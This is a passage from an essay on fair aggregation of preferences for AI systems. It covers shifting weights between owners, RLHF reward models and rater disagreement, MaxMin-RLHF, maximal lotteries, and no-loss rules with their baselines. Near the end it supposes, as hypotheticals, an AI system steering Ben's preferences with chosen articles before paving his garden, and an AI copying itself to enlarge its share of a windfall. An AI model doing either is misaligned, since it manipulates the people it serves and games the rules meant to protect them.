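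If the robot always halves the cake, each owner gets 20. If it gives a red cake entirely to Alice and a green cake entirely to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. No fixed weights can produce this colour-based split, because the robot halves the cake whatever its colour when Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it always gives the whole cake to the same owner. With shifting weights that start out equal, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, so she gets all of it.

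The bet is better for both owners only if they disagree so strongly that each is more than two thirds sure of their own prediction. If each were 60% sure, they would expect 18 from the bet and would prefer to halve the cake.

But Alice and Bob can't both be right. Someone who thought the two colours equally likely would value the bet at only 15 for each of them, less than they would get from halving the cake. If the true probability of a red cake is p, the bet is worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. These add up to 30, while the two halves add up to 40, so at least one of them is mistaken in preferring the bet. Some philosophers accept the Pareto principle when outcomes are certain but not when they are uncertain, and this case seems a good reason to hesitate before applying it to bets. Two owners who insist on their own beliefs may still prefer the bet, but nobody else has to approve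 of it.

Critch assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and that neither wants to change their mind as a result. This is unrealistic if Bob has seen the baker's order and Alice hasn't, because she should ask him what was in it before she bets. Critch suggests that in such cases one owner might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information, but leaves the details to later work.

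### The owner who turns out to be wrong

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a simple system with shifting weights and tested it on a simulated frozen lake laid out as a grid. The first owner wanted the system to reach goal 1 and was certain every move would work. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed it had a 20% chance of slipping in the wrong direction on each move.

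In one run, no move slipped. The system first headed for goal 2, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The first owner had given each success a probability of 1, and the second owner had given it 0.8. After eight successes, the second owner's weight relative to the first's had therefore fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value.

In another run, the first move slipped. The first owner had thought this impossible, so their weight fell to zero and could never recover, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. If they had allowed a 1% chance of a slip, their relative weight would have fallen to a twentieth of its starting value, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it. Anyone who shares a system like this therefore risks permanently losing all their weight if they treat a possible outcome as impossible.

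Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing owner would expect at each point. In the run without slips, the second owner's expectations stayed high until the system turned around, then fell sharply. The researchers warn that an owner in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

The same problem could undo the bet about the cake. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and may demand half. Alice would lose by agreeing, but if Bob can switch the robot off, she may have to give in. Suppose Alice expects Bob to force an even split if he loses, while she would keep her side of the bargain. She then expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 from the bet and would do better to insist on halving the cake from the start. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach makes agreements more attractive only if the owners will still honour them after losing a bet.

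The rule for shifting weights also doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch notes that serving one owner and ignoring the other is Pareto efficient, though two nations would hardly agree to it. If Bob's weight starts at zero, it stays there however good his predictions are. A workable agreement must give each owner at least as much as they could expect without it, so both have a reason to exaggerate how well they would do alone. They may also misreport their beliefs or preferences. Critch lists these as problems for later work. Nash's rule has much the same problems when two people can lie about their utilities.

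### Would a coin toss be fairer?

The economist Peter Diamond objected to a different part of Harsanyi's argument, the premise that a joint decision-maker should rank prospects by expected utility. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), he pointed out that this premise makes a fair lottery no better than picking a winner.

Suppose Alice and Bob's system has one concert ticket to give away, which is worth 1 to whichever of them gets it. With weights of 0.5 each, giving the ticket to Alice, giving it to Bob and tossing a coin for it all have an expected score of 0.5, so the system has to rank the three options equally. Many people would say the toss is better because it gives both a chance. The Pareto principle can't settle this, because Alice would rather get the ticket for certain than toss for it, and Bob would rather toss for it than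 let Alice have it.

Harsanyi answered Diamond in *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (1975), arguing that giving lotteries a moral value of their own has very counterintuitive consequences. It is hard to see when the system should stop tossing the coin. Suppose Alice wins the toss. If tossing a coin is better than giving her the ticket, the system should toss again, and by the same reasoning it should never hand over the ticket. A defender of Diamond can reply that Bob has already had his chance. That seems right, but it means the system has to consider how it reached a decision as well as what could happen next.

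Another reply is to count fairness as part of the outcome. If Alice and Bob each gain 0.1 utility from knowing that the procedure was fair, the toss scores 0.6, more than giving the ticket to either of them would. Harsanyi's theorem then needs no change. But this reply works only if Alice and Bob care about the procedure, and someone who shares Diamond's intuition may think the toss is fairer even if the owners don't care about it.

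One can also accept the objection and give up the premise. For example, a system that multiplied the owners' expected utilities would score the toss at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a certain award to either owner at zero. In 1992, the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal developed a theory that allows this kind of preference for lotteries.

An AI system that makes many decisions may need something like a coin toss even if Diamond is wrong. Suppose it gives away a hundred tickets, one at a time, and each is worth the same to whoever gets it. If Alice's weight is 0.51, she gets all hundred. Nobody can set weights precisely enough to justify letting the difference between 0.49 and 0.51 decide who gets every ticket. Alice and Bob would do well to have the system toss a coin or alternate between them whenever the scores are close.

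## One language model trained on many people's ratings

Alice and Bob could at least argue about their weights. The people whose ratings shape a language model usually never meet, and the standard training method ignores which of them preferred what. Developers call that method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, divide it into three steps:

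1. The developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it further on good examples of the task. The result is the reference model.
2. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score (its reward), so that the scores predict the raters' choices as well as possible.
3. The developer trains the language model to give answers with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model.

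The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1/(1 + e^(B's reward − A's reward)).

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%. The third step then maximises

average reward − β × divergence from the reference model.

The divergence is zero when the two models give every answer equally often, and β sets how much drifting costs.

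Disagreement between raters disappears in the second step. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A and 40 prefer B. The rewards fit best when A's is higher than B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.405. They would be the same if every rater were undecided and picked A 60% of the time. Chakraborty and colleagues show that, in general, the fitted model reproduces an average of different groups' preferences, weighted by how much of the feedback each group supplies. A group that rates twice as many pairs therefore gets twice the weight, even though nobody chose that weighting.

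This averaging is sensible when a question has a right answer and raters sometimes get it wrong. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, point out that averaging is harder to defend when people disagree because they have different values. In that case, the forty raters who prefer B may not be mistaken.

### Sixty raters against forty

Suppose each rater's utility is the probability that the model gives their favourite answer. If the model gives A with probability p, the 60 raters who prefer A each have a utility of p, and the 40 who prefer B each have a utility of 1 − p. Raising p helps the first group and hurts the second, so always giving A, always giving B and every random mixture of the two are Pareto efficient. This is the same problem as dividing a dollar between two people, with the model's answers in place of the money.

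| Selection rule | How often the model gives A | Utility to each of the 60 | Utility to each of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off group | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Proportional | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Maximizing the sum of utilities gives the same result as majority rule, because 60p + 40(1 − p) is largest when p is 1. If the 40 cared twice as much about the answer as the 60, always giving B would maximize the sum instead. But a rater who can only pick one of two answers cannot show how much they care.

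Nash's rule gives either of the other two results, depending on who counts as a bargainer. If each of the 100 raters counts as one, the product of their utilities is p^60 × (1 − p)^40, which is largest at p = 60%. If each group counts as one, the product is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 50%.

### When every rater agrees and the reward model doesn't

Ge and colleagues prove that RLHF can fail to respect even the preferences that all raters share. In their setting, each answer has a list of numbers describing its features, and the reward must be linear, meaning a weighted sum of those numbers. This simplifies real reward models, which compute the features with a large neural network and often take a weighted sum of them at the end.

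The table shows a four-answer version of their counterexample. Each answer has two features, detail and clarity, measured relative to answer 3. Sixty raters rank the answers by detail plus three times clarity, and the other 40 rank them only by detail, preferring less. Every rater compares every pair of answers.

| Answer | Detail | Clarity | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
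| 1 | 200 | 100 | 500 | −200 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 400 | −100 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.002 |

All 100 raters prefer answer 4 to answer 3, yet answer 3 gets the higher reward. The best-fitting linear reward gives about 0.0017 per point of detail and 0.0016 per point of clarity. These weights are largely determined by five of the six comparisons, which involve large differences between answers and split the raters 60 to 40. Answer 4 therefore gains less reward from its one extra point of clarity than it loses from having two fewer points of detail.

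Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the size of rewards. When raters disagree, large positive or negative rewards increase the loss because they make confident predictions that some raters will contradict. Minimizing the loss therefore keeps rewards limited, and the fitted rewards mainly reflect comparisons that are common or involve big differences. They may get a comparison with a small difference wrong even if every rater agrees about it.

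The result covers all the usual ways of measuring how badly a reward model fits, including Bradley–Terry. It depends on the restriction to linear rewards. Ge and colleagues note that Bradley–Terry passes the Pareto test if each answer can have any reward at all, but such a reward model couldn't score an answer that nobody had rated. (A later paper found a wrong value in their proof, but says it is easy to correct.)

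One possible repair is to count only which answer the majority prefers in each pair, but provably no linear rule using only this information can always respect unanimous preferences. A second is a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. An answer's Copeland score is the number of other answers it beats in majority votes. The rule considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It chooses among them by putting the answer with the highest possible Copeland score first, then doing the same for second place, and so on.

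In the example, this repair ranks the answers 1, 2, 4, 3. It puts answer 4 above answer 3, as everyone wants. The rest of the ranking is exactly the majority's, so the 40 get their way only where they agree with the 60. Passing the Pareto test didn't require following the majority. Ge and colleagues also needed a selection rule to get a complete ranking, and they chose one that favours majorities.

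### How often does it happen?

Ge and colleagues call their results theoretical and did not set out to outperform existing methods. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measured the failures on real preferences. They used data from 2,710 votes. In each vote, five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each trial combined 500 of these votes and fitted a linear reward to them.

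| Method | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Their method lets each statement's reward deviate from the linear formula by its own amount, so the rewards can satisfy every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as are consistent with each other. It keeps these deviations small and adds a penalty for each comparison the linear part gets wrong. Only the linear part can score new answers, so the table counts only the linear part's mistakes.

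Reversing one unanimous preference in 45 is uncommon but not negligible. The much larger change is in majority preferences, and it is an improvement only if the majority ought to win. Nasipuri and colleagues counted mistakes on the same votes they had used for fitting, so the figures don't measure how well either method would do on new votes.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more complicated reward models can still fail the Pareto test, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer. They also show that a linear reward respects every preference that all raters share, even about answers they never saw, if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, the two answers are always the same distance apart, and some further assumptions hold. Real comparison data looks nothing like this, but a developer could bring it closer by collecting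 more of the neglected kinds of pair or giving them extra weight.

With many raters, the Pareto test rarely applies. If each of 100 raters independently has a 95% chance of preferring one answer, the chance that they all do is about 0.6%. Hollender and Kraiczy think the test matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model that fails the test can then favour an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

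### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF to protect minorities. It assigns each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts their choices, refits each group's reward model, and repeats. It then trains the language model to maximize the lowest average reward among the groups, with the usual penalty for diverging from the reference model.

To show why this might be needed, they mixed two simulated groups in different proportions and fitted a single reward model to all the comparisons. The table shows how often that model correctly predicted each group's choices.

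| Larger group : smaller group | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At 10:1, the reward model predicts the smaller group's choices less accurately than a coin toss would. Most of that drop in accuracy already occurs at 2:1, so a group doesn't have to be tiny to lose its influence.

They then trained Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, for three pairs of groups and compared the results with the original model. By the smaller group's standards, the new model won only 45–46% of comparisons after standard training on 10:1 data, but 56–60% after MaxMin-RLHF. The larger group also did slightly better under MaxMin-RLHF, by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points, which would make the switch a Pareto improvement. But with only 50 test prompts, differences that small could easily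 be chance. The smaller group's gains are more convincing because they were at least ten points for all three pairs.

OpenAI's GPT-4 simulated the raters and also judged the results. The simulated groups had clear, consistent tastes, and MaxMin-RLHF sorted every user into the correct group within four rounds. Real people may not fall into such clear groups. These 2024 experiments used models that are small by current standards, so they show that the method can work but not how well it would perform today.

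Even if it works perfectly, the rule ignores how many people are in each group. If 99 raters preferred A and one preferred B, the rule would give B half the time. Its results also depend on the arbitrary units of each group's rewards. If we double the numbers in the second group's reward function, the model in the 60/40 example gives A two thirds of the time instead of half.

*MPO* (2025) relates the rule to the weighted sums of the previous section. Maximising the lowest reward is the same as maximising a weighted sum with the least favourable weights. Nobody has to choose the weights, but only because the rule puts all the weight on whichever group is currently worst off.

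### Ranks instead of rewards

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) try to avoid comparing rewards. They ask each person how a policy ranks among all possible policies. A policy is a complete plan for how the system will act, which in the 60/40 example is the probability p of giving A. Someone who prefers A likes a policy with p = 0.7 better than 70% of all policies, while someone who prefers B likes it better than 30%. Doubling anyone's rewards doesn't change these percentages.

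Alamdari and colleagues use these ranks in several rules, and in the 60/40 example three of them give different answers:

- **Maximum quantile fairness** makes the lowest rank that anyone gives the policy as high as possible. The model gives A 50% of the time.
- **The proportional veto core** lets any share of the people, if they agree, veto the same share of the policies. The 60 veto every policy that gives A less than 60% of the time, and the 40 veto every policy that gives it more. The model gives A 60% of the time.
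- **The Borda count** adds up everyone's ranks. The model always gives A.

Quantile fairness guarantees a policy that each person likes at least as much as about 37% of all policies (the exact limit is 1/e), however many people there are and whatever they want.

They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who watches over five warehouses and can visit only one at a time. In one version, five people each care about a different warehouse. In another, ten people each care about a random selection of warehouses. They multiplied each person's losses by a random number, so that people's rewards were on different scales. To judge the results, they rescaled everyone's outcome to run from 0 to 1. The Gini index below measures inequality and is zero when everyone does equally well. The geometric mean is a version of Nash's product.

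| Rule | Gini index, five people | Geometric mean, five people | Gini index, ten people | Geometric mean, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Best outcome for the worst off | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Maximum quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The worst-off rule did badly because it gave priority to whoever had the largest recorded losses, and the random multipliers had made some people's losses look larger than others'. The test was therefore bound to favour methods that ignore scale. Ignoring scale would be a defect if one person really did have ten times as much to lose.

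Ranks also depend on which policies we count. Suppose we add a third answer, A2, that rewords A, so the 60 like both equally and the 40 dislike both equally. Policies that rarely give B now make up a larger share of all policies, and maximum quantile fairness gives A or A2 71% of the time instead of 50%. This seems a serious problem for a language model, which can phrase almost anything in thousands of ways. Estimating the ranks would also be hard. Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies for an inspector who could face only 243 situations.

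### Maximal lotteries

Other researchers accept majority rule and object that RLHF doesn't follow it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier proof that standard RLHF in effect uses an ordinary Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks it above another answer.

Adding a third answer, C, to the 60/40 example shows the problem. The 60 rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40, so RLHF favours B. Without C, A would win. Everyone prefers B to C, so the model should never give C, but including C still changes which answer wins.

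Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose maximal lotteries instead. A lottery gives each answer a probability, and it is maximal if, when we draw one answer from it and one from any other lottery, a random rater is at least as likely to prefer the first answer as the second. If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always picks it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, the lottery picks each a third of the time. Adding a reworded copy of an answer doesn't change the other answers' chances, so the rule avoids the problem with A2.

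They tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, by asking it for its favourite colour. Each training set had 2,048 comparisons from an invented population.

| Population | Standard RLHF | Training for a maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Two colours, 60% prefer blue | Blue | Blue |
| The same people with green added | Red | Blue |
| Preferences that go in a circle | One colour, always the same | Each colour about a third of the time |

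The results match the theory closely, as expected with three possible answers and no noise from real raters. They don't show that the method would improve a useful assistant.

Maximal lotteries do not protect minorities either. With only A and B to choose from, a model that always gives A beats every mixture, and the 40 get nothing. A maximal lottery is random only when no answer beats all the others, so the randomness settles ties and cycles between majorities but does not share the outcome between a majority and a minority.

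### What the reference model decides

All of this leaves out the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In the 60/40 example, the best policy under the standard formula satisfies

odds of A after training = odds of A in the reference model × 1.5^(1/β).

| Reference model gives A | After training with a strong penalty (β = 1) | After training with a weak penalty (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
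| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

With a strong penalty and a reference model that gives the answers equally often, the trained model happens to follow the proportional rule. If the reference model instead gives the majority's favourite 10% of the time, the same raters and penalty raise that to only 14%. An answer that the reference model never gives stays at zero whatever the raters think of it, much as an owner in the previous section could permanently lose all their weight.

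The reference model got its habits from the people who wrote its training text and example answers, so the penalty gives them influence alongside the raters. Maura-Rivero and colleagues worry that RLHF leaves a model somewhere between the raters' winner and an unaligned pretrained model. The developer decides where by choosing β, often for technical reasons, such as preventing gibberish that the reward model scores highly.

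The penalty limits how much the model changes overall from the reference model, regardless of whom the change hurts. The reference model therefore doesn't protect anyone the way a baseline in bargaining does. If it gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, training cuts the chance that the 40 get their favourite from 50% to 2%. A rule that nobody may do worse than under the reference model would forbid any change in this example.

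### Norms instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a better way to combine preferences would not fix the main problem, which is that the preferences people express may not reflect their welfare, their values or what others would accept. A student might pick the answer that does her homework for her and still agree that a tutor shouldn't give it. The paper also objects that trying to satisfy combined preferences gives people a reason to misreport what they want, and that one combined objective suits neither people's varied interests nor their varied uses for AI.

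Their alternative is to align each system with norms that fit its role, such as tutor or general assistant, and to have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those norms. Maura-Rivero and colleagues raise a related problem for their own method when they note that an answer may suit a comedy show but not a professional setting. A rater who picks between two answers without knowing the setting can't tell the developer which setting they had in mind.

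A developer can meet part of the criticism and still use ratings by asking raters which answer a good tutor would give, instead of which they like better. Anthropic has done something similar by asking raters to judge answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But the developer still has to combine the judgments, and Hollender and Kraiczy's results show that a reward model fitted to a few principles can violate all of them at once.

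People who negotiate also have to choose between efficient outcomes. If 60 people want the tutor to give hints and 40 want full solutions, both norms are efficient, and so is alternating between them. As in other bargaining, the result would depend partly on the baseline. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour procedures based on agreement, which at least give the 40 a chance to refuse. They present their paper as a research agenda and say they don't aim to prove any one of its claims decisively.

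The strongest part of their proposal is probably using many systems. Always A, always B and the mixtures between them were efficient only because one model had to treat everybody alike. With two tutors, one for each group, all 100 people could have what they want, and any mixture would be inefficient. This works as long as one person's answers don't affect anyone else. If some people want a model that explains how to pick locks and their neighbours don't want such a model to exist, giving each group its own model won't satisfy both.

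## An AI system forbidden to make anyone worse off

In the 60/40 example, the training method didn't limit how much the minority could lose. A developer could add a limit by using the Pareto principle as a constraint, so that the system made only Pareto improvements on some baseline and otherwise left things as they were.

The no-loss rule protects people from being sacrificed for a larger total gain. Suppose an action would bring 999 people $10 each and cost Carol $1,000. A system that adds up dollars would go ahead. Under the no-loss rule, it could go ahead only if the others paid Carol back, at about a dollar each. This is stricter than the test proposed by Kaldor and Hicks, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers. The rule also doesn't weight people's interests, so it protects Carol even if the developer thinks she hardly matters.

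### Ten instalments

Suppose $1,000 arrives in ten instalments of $100, and an AI system serving ten people decides who gets each one. It gives the first to Alice. She gains and nobody loses, so this is a Pareto improvement. The same is true each time it gives her one of the other nine. Alice ends up with all $1,000, and the other nine people get nothing.

Nobody has to plan this. A system that gives each instalment to whoever can earn the most with it might choose Alice first because she has a slightly faster computer. She buys a better one with the money, which makes her the best choice next time too.

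If the baseline is whatever people have just before each step, the system can never take back what it has given Alice. It can still reach an equal division of $100 each after paying her one instalment, but not after two, because she then has $200. If Alice gets the first k instalments, the other nine people can get at most 1,000 − 100k dollars between them.

The developer could instead compare the final result with what people had before the first instalment. The system could then take some money back from Alice, since she would still be better off than at the start. But it wouldn't have to, because giving her all $1,000 passes this test as well.

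### Worse off than what?

Maria translates manuals for $50,000 a year. An AI system proposes to automate her work and use part of the savings to pay her $50,000 a year for the rest of her career. The table compares this offer with what she would have in ten years under three baselines, in today's prices.

| Baseline | Maria's income in the baseline | Effect of the plan on Maria |
|---|---|---|
| What she earns now | $50,000 | No change |
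| The future she expected without AI, with 2% growth a year | $60,950 | Loses $10,950 |
| A future where this system does nothing but other companies automate her work | $20,000 | Gains $30,000 |

The plan obeys the rule if the baseline is her present income, but not if it is the future she expected. Under the last baseline, the system could pay her as little as $20,000 and still obey the rule.

Present income is the easiest baseline to check. The other two depend on forecasts of a world that will never exist, so a developer who wanted a plan to pass could choose a pessimistic forecast. After a few years of payments, Maria would probably treat them as her baseline, as Alaskans did with their dividends.

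Another problem with present holdings is that people may have no right to them. If a system helps the police return a stolen car, the thief is worse off. To allow such help, the developer has to decide what people are entitled to before applying the rule.

Risk makes the baseline even harder to define. Suppose a new hospital schedule would cut each patient's risk of death from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. Among a million patients, about 100 would die instead of 200. But some of those 100 might have survived under the old schedule. If the rule applies to what actually happens to each person, it forbids the new schedule. Applying the rule to people's prospects seems much better, but then it no longer guarantees that nobody will end up worse off.

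### Threats

When the baseline is what happens without an agreement, each side has a reason to make that outcome worse for the other. Demski gives the example of two people, call them Alice and Bob, splitting a dollar when Alice can destroy $20 of Bob's money at no cost. Suppose both value every dollar equally. If they don't agree, they lose the dollar and Alice destroys Bob's $20.

From that baseline, Bob gains $20 just by keeping his own money. If Alice gets x dollars, her gain is x and Bob's is 21 − x. Nash's rule maximizes the product of these gains, which rises as x goes from 0 to 1, so Alice gets the entire dollar. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives her about 95 cents.

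A much smaller threat would be enough to get Alice the whole dollar. If she could destroy T of Bob's dollars, Nash's rule would give her (1 + T)/2 dollars, up to a maximum of $1, so she would only need to be able to destroy $1. If she could destroy all of Bob's $20 and the rule could divide that money too, she would get $10.50.

The no-loss rule doesn't prevent this, because Bob is better off with $20 than with nothing. Taking present holdings as the baseline would protect him. But if people knew when the system would record their holdings, they would have a reason to grab what they could beforehand.

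The baseline could instead be based on what each person would do for their own benefit if they couldn't bargain. This excludes Alice's threat if carrying it out would cost her even a cent. In Demski's example it costs her nothing, so she has no selfish reason to do it or to refrain. She could also claim to enjoy destroying Bob's money, which would make the threat look like an ordinary preference. Demski expects baselines designed to exclude threats to encourage people to misrepresent their preferences in this way.

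### One person's veto

Suppose 100 people, including Alice, want their AI system to build a park. Another person, Victor, has preferences exactly opposite to Alice's, so he dislikes every change she likes. Building the park would make Victor worse off, so it can't be a Pareto improvement, however much the 100 people want it. The only changes that could be Pareto improvements are ones that leave both Alice and Victor indifferent.

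If Alice is never indifferent between two outcomes, every outcome is Pareto efficient. The Pareto principle then lets the system choose any outcome if used as a ranking, but only the baseline if used as a constraint.

A very large group can have the same problem without anyone like Victor, because unanimity is rare even among 100 raters. Conflicting moral views make a veto more likely. If one person thinks the law should punish blasphemy and another thinks it shouldn't, any change to that law will go against somebody's preferences.

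A veto is also worth money. If the park is worth $1,000 to each of the 100 people, Victor could demand almost $100,000 to withdraw his objection. Someone who didn't mind the park could pretend to hate it and make the same demand.

The others could exclude Victor from the group, but then the rule would no longer protect him, and they could exclude other inconvenient people just as easily. A milder solution is to count only people's preferences about their own lives. Victor would lose his veto over the park unless it affected him directly, but Alice's wish for her sister to recover from an illness wouldn't count either.

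### Lewd, Prude and a book

Giving people control over their own lives can conflict with the Pareto principle, even if the control is very limited. Sen (1970) begins *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* with someone who prefers pink walls to white ones. He thinks society should let them have pink walls, even if most people would rather see white. He also thinks you should be free to choose whether you sleep on your back or your belly.

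Sen's best-known example involves two people, Lewd and Prude, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy corrupting Prude with it even more. Prude wants nobody to read it, but thinks it less dangerous to read it himself than to let Lewd read it (Crooked Timber, *Lewd and Prude*, 2009). Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) gives their full rankings.

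| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Under personal liberty, Lewd decides between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, and would choose to read it. Prude likewise decides between Prude reading it and nobody reading it, and would choose not to read it. But both prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle ranks Prude reading it higher. The three judgments form a cycle, as Econlib points out. Nobody reading the book is better than Prude reading it, which is better than Lewd reading it, which is better than nobody reading it.

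An AI system under the no-loss rule would avoid the cycle, but only by ignoring liberty. Its options would depend on where the book was at the start.

| Baseline | Changes the rule permits |
|---|---|
| Nobody reads it | None, because Prude dislikes both alternatives |
| Prude reads it | None, because Lewd dislikes both alternatives |
| Lewd reads it | Get Prude to read it instead |

If Lewd has the book, the system is allowed to take it and give it to Prude, even though Lewd would enjoy it and Prude wishes nobody would read it. The system is then forbidden to help Prude stop reading, because that would make Lewd worse off.

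One reply is that Lewd and Prude could make a deal in which Prude reads the book and Lewd doesn't. If both freely agree, neither gives up the right to make his own choices. That seems correct, but the deal would be hard to enforce. Once Lewd had given up the book, Prude would want to put it away, so someone would have to make sure he kept reading.

A better solution may be to use the Pareto principle to choose a set of rights and then let people exercise them as they like. The system would let Lewd and Prude each decide what to read, and look for Pareto improvements elsewhere. It would sometimes have to pass up an outcome that everybody preferred, though in this example that seems a small loss.

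Someone would still have to decide which matters are personal. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can arise even if the theory allows people to understand the same events differently. Some had hoped that allowing this would ease the conflict.

### Whose losses count?

A rule against making anyone worse off has to specify who counts. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) assigns each human or AI agent a weight between zero and one, which represents how far an institution treats that agent as having welfare. Its Pareto comparisons include every agent with a weight above zero.

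This makes protection all or nothing. An agent with a weight of 0.01 can veto a change just as easily as one with a weight of 1, while an agent with a weight of zero has no protection. If we think there is a 1% chance that an AI system can suffer, giving it a veto and giving it no protection both seem wrong. Animals raise the same difficulty, since almost no building project will pass if insects count, but the system may do anything to them that no human objects to if they don't.

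Perrier points out that AI agents might also copy themselves, merge or split, so we would need a rule for what counts as the same agent. Copying makes little difference to the no-loss rule, because a million copies with the same preferences would object to the same changes as the original. Copying matters much more if every agent gets an equal share. An AI system that shared a windfall with nine people could raise its share from 10% to over 99% by making a thousand copies of itself.

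An AI system might also change the preferences we use to judge losses. Suppose a system could save money by paving over Ben's garden. It first shows him a month of carefully chosen articles about how much time gardening wastes. By the end he no longer cares about the garden, so paving it does not make him worse off by his new preferences.

Perrier calls this kind of influence a manipulation externality and distinguishes it from changes that come from a person's own learning or from public information. That distinction is hard to apply if every article was public and true. If we instead judged the loss by Ben's old preferences, someone who had lost interest in gardening on their own would have to keep the garden.

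### Equal shares and guaranteed minimums

One way to fix this for a windfall is to use equal division as the baseline. Each of the ten stakeholders would then start with a claim to $10 of every $100 instalment, so the system couldn't give everything to Alice without making the others worse off. Equal division would also help Bob, who would be entitled to his $20 and half of the dollar whatever Alice threatened to do.

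When selfish people share cash, an equal split is already efficient, so choosing it as the baseline settles the division and the no-loss rule adds nothing. Anyone who thinks Paul should get more than $500 because he is poorer will object to the baseline. If people want different goods, they can still gain by trading from equal shares, as Ann and Ben did.

Many decisions involve nothing to divide, and the closest equivalent to equal shares may be to give everyone the same chance of deciding. In the 60/40 example, this would mean giving answer A 60% of the time. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study this rule, assuming that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They show that nobody could gain by lying about their preferences, and that one model could at least approximately produce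 the same average results without drawing a person at random each time.

They also prove that the rule can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the highest possible total welfare when a few people care intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefer the opposite. Another drawback of using the rule as a baseline is that if Victor might be the one who decides, everybody's baseline includes some chance of whatever he would do to them.

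A guaranteed minimum leaves the system more freedom. If each of the ten stakeholders must get at least $50 of the $1,000, Alice could get up to $550. Somebody has to choose the minimum, and it does not determine who should get the other $500. The timing of payments also matters. If the first five instalments go to Alice and no more money arrives, the others get nothing. Paying the minimums first avoids this risk.

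A guaranteed minimum also removes most vetoes. Victor, for example, couldn't block the park once he had his guaranteed share. But if the minimum completely replaces the no-loss rule, the system could take almost everything from someone rich without violating the minimum. After enormous growth, even a small share of the total could guarantee everyone a good life, but the guarantee would still leave most of a rich person's wealth unprotected.

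### Limits on harm

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximizing total welfare while limiting how much anyone may lose. Their baseline is a model that chooses at random between two options. They summarize a model's effects by how much more of each feature of the options it delivers than random choice would. A person's welfare is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by how much that person values the feature.

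Because welfare is a weighted sum, a limit on someone's loss is a linear inequality, and standard methods can find the best outcome that satisfies all the limits. This is equivalent to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise lose too much, so the limits are another way to set the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. As the limits get stricter, each further step reduces total welfare by at least as much as the previous one.

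To see how a limit affects a veto, suppose 99 people prefer answer A, Victor prefers B, and all 100 care equally. Victor does best if the model always gives B. The table shows how often the model may give A if he can lose no more than a given fraction of what he would gain in that case.

| Largest loss, as a fraction of Victor's best-case gain | How often the model may give A |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50% |
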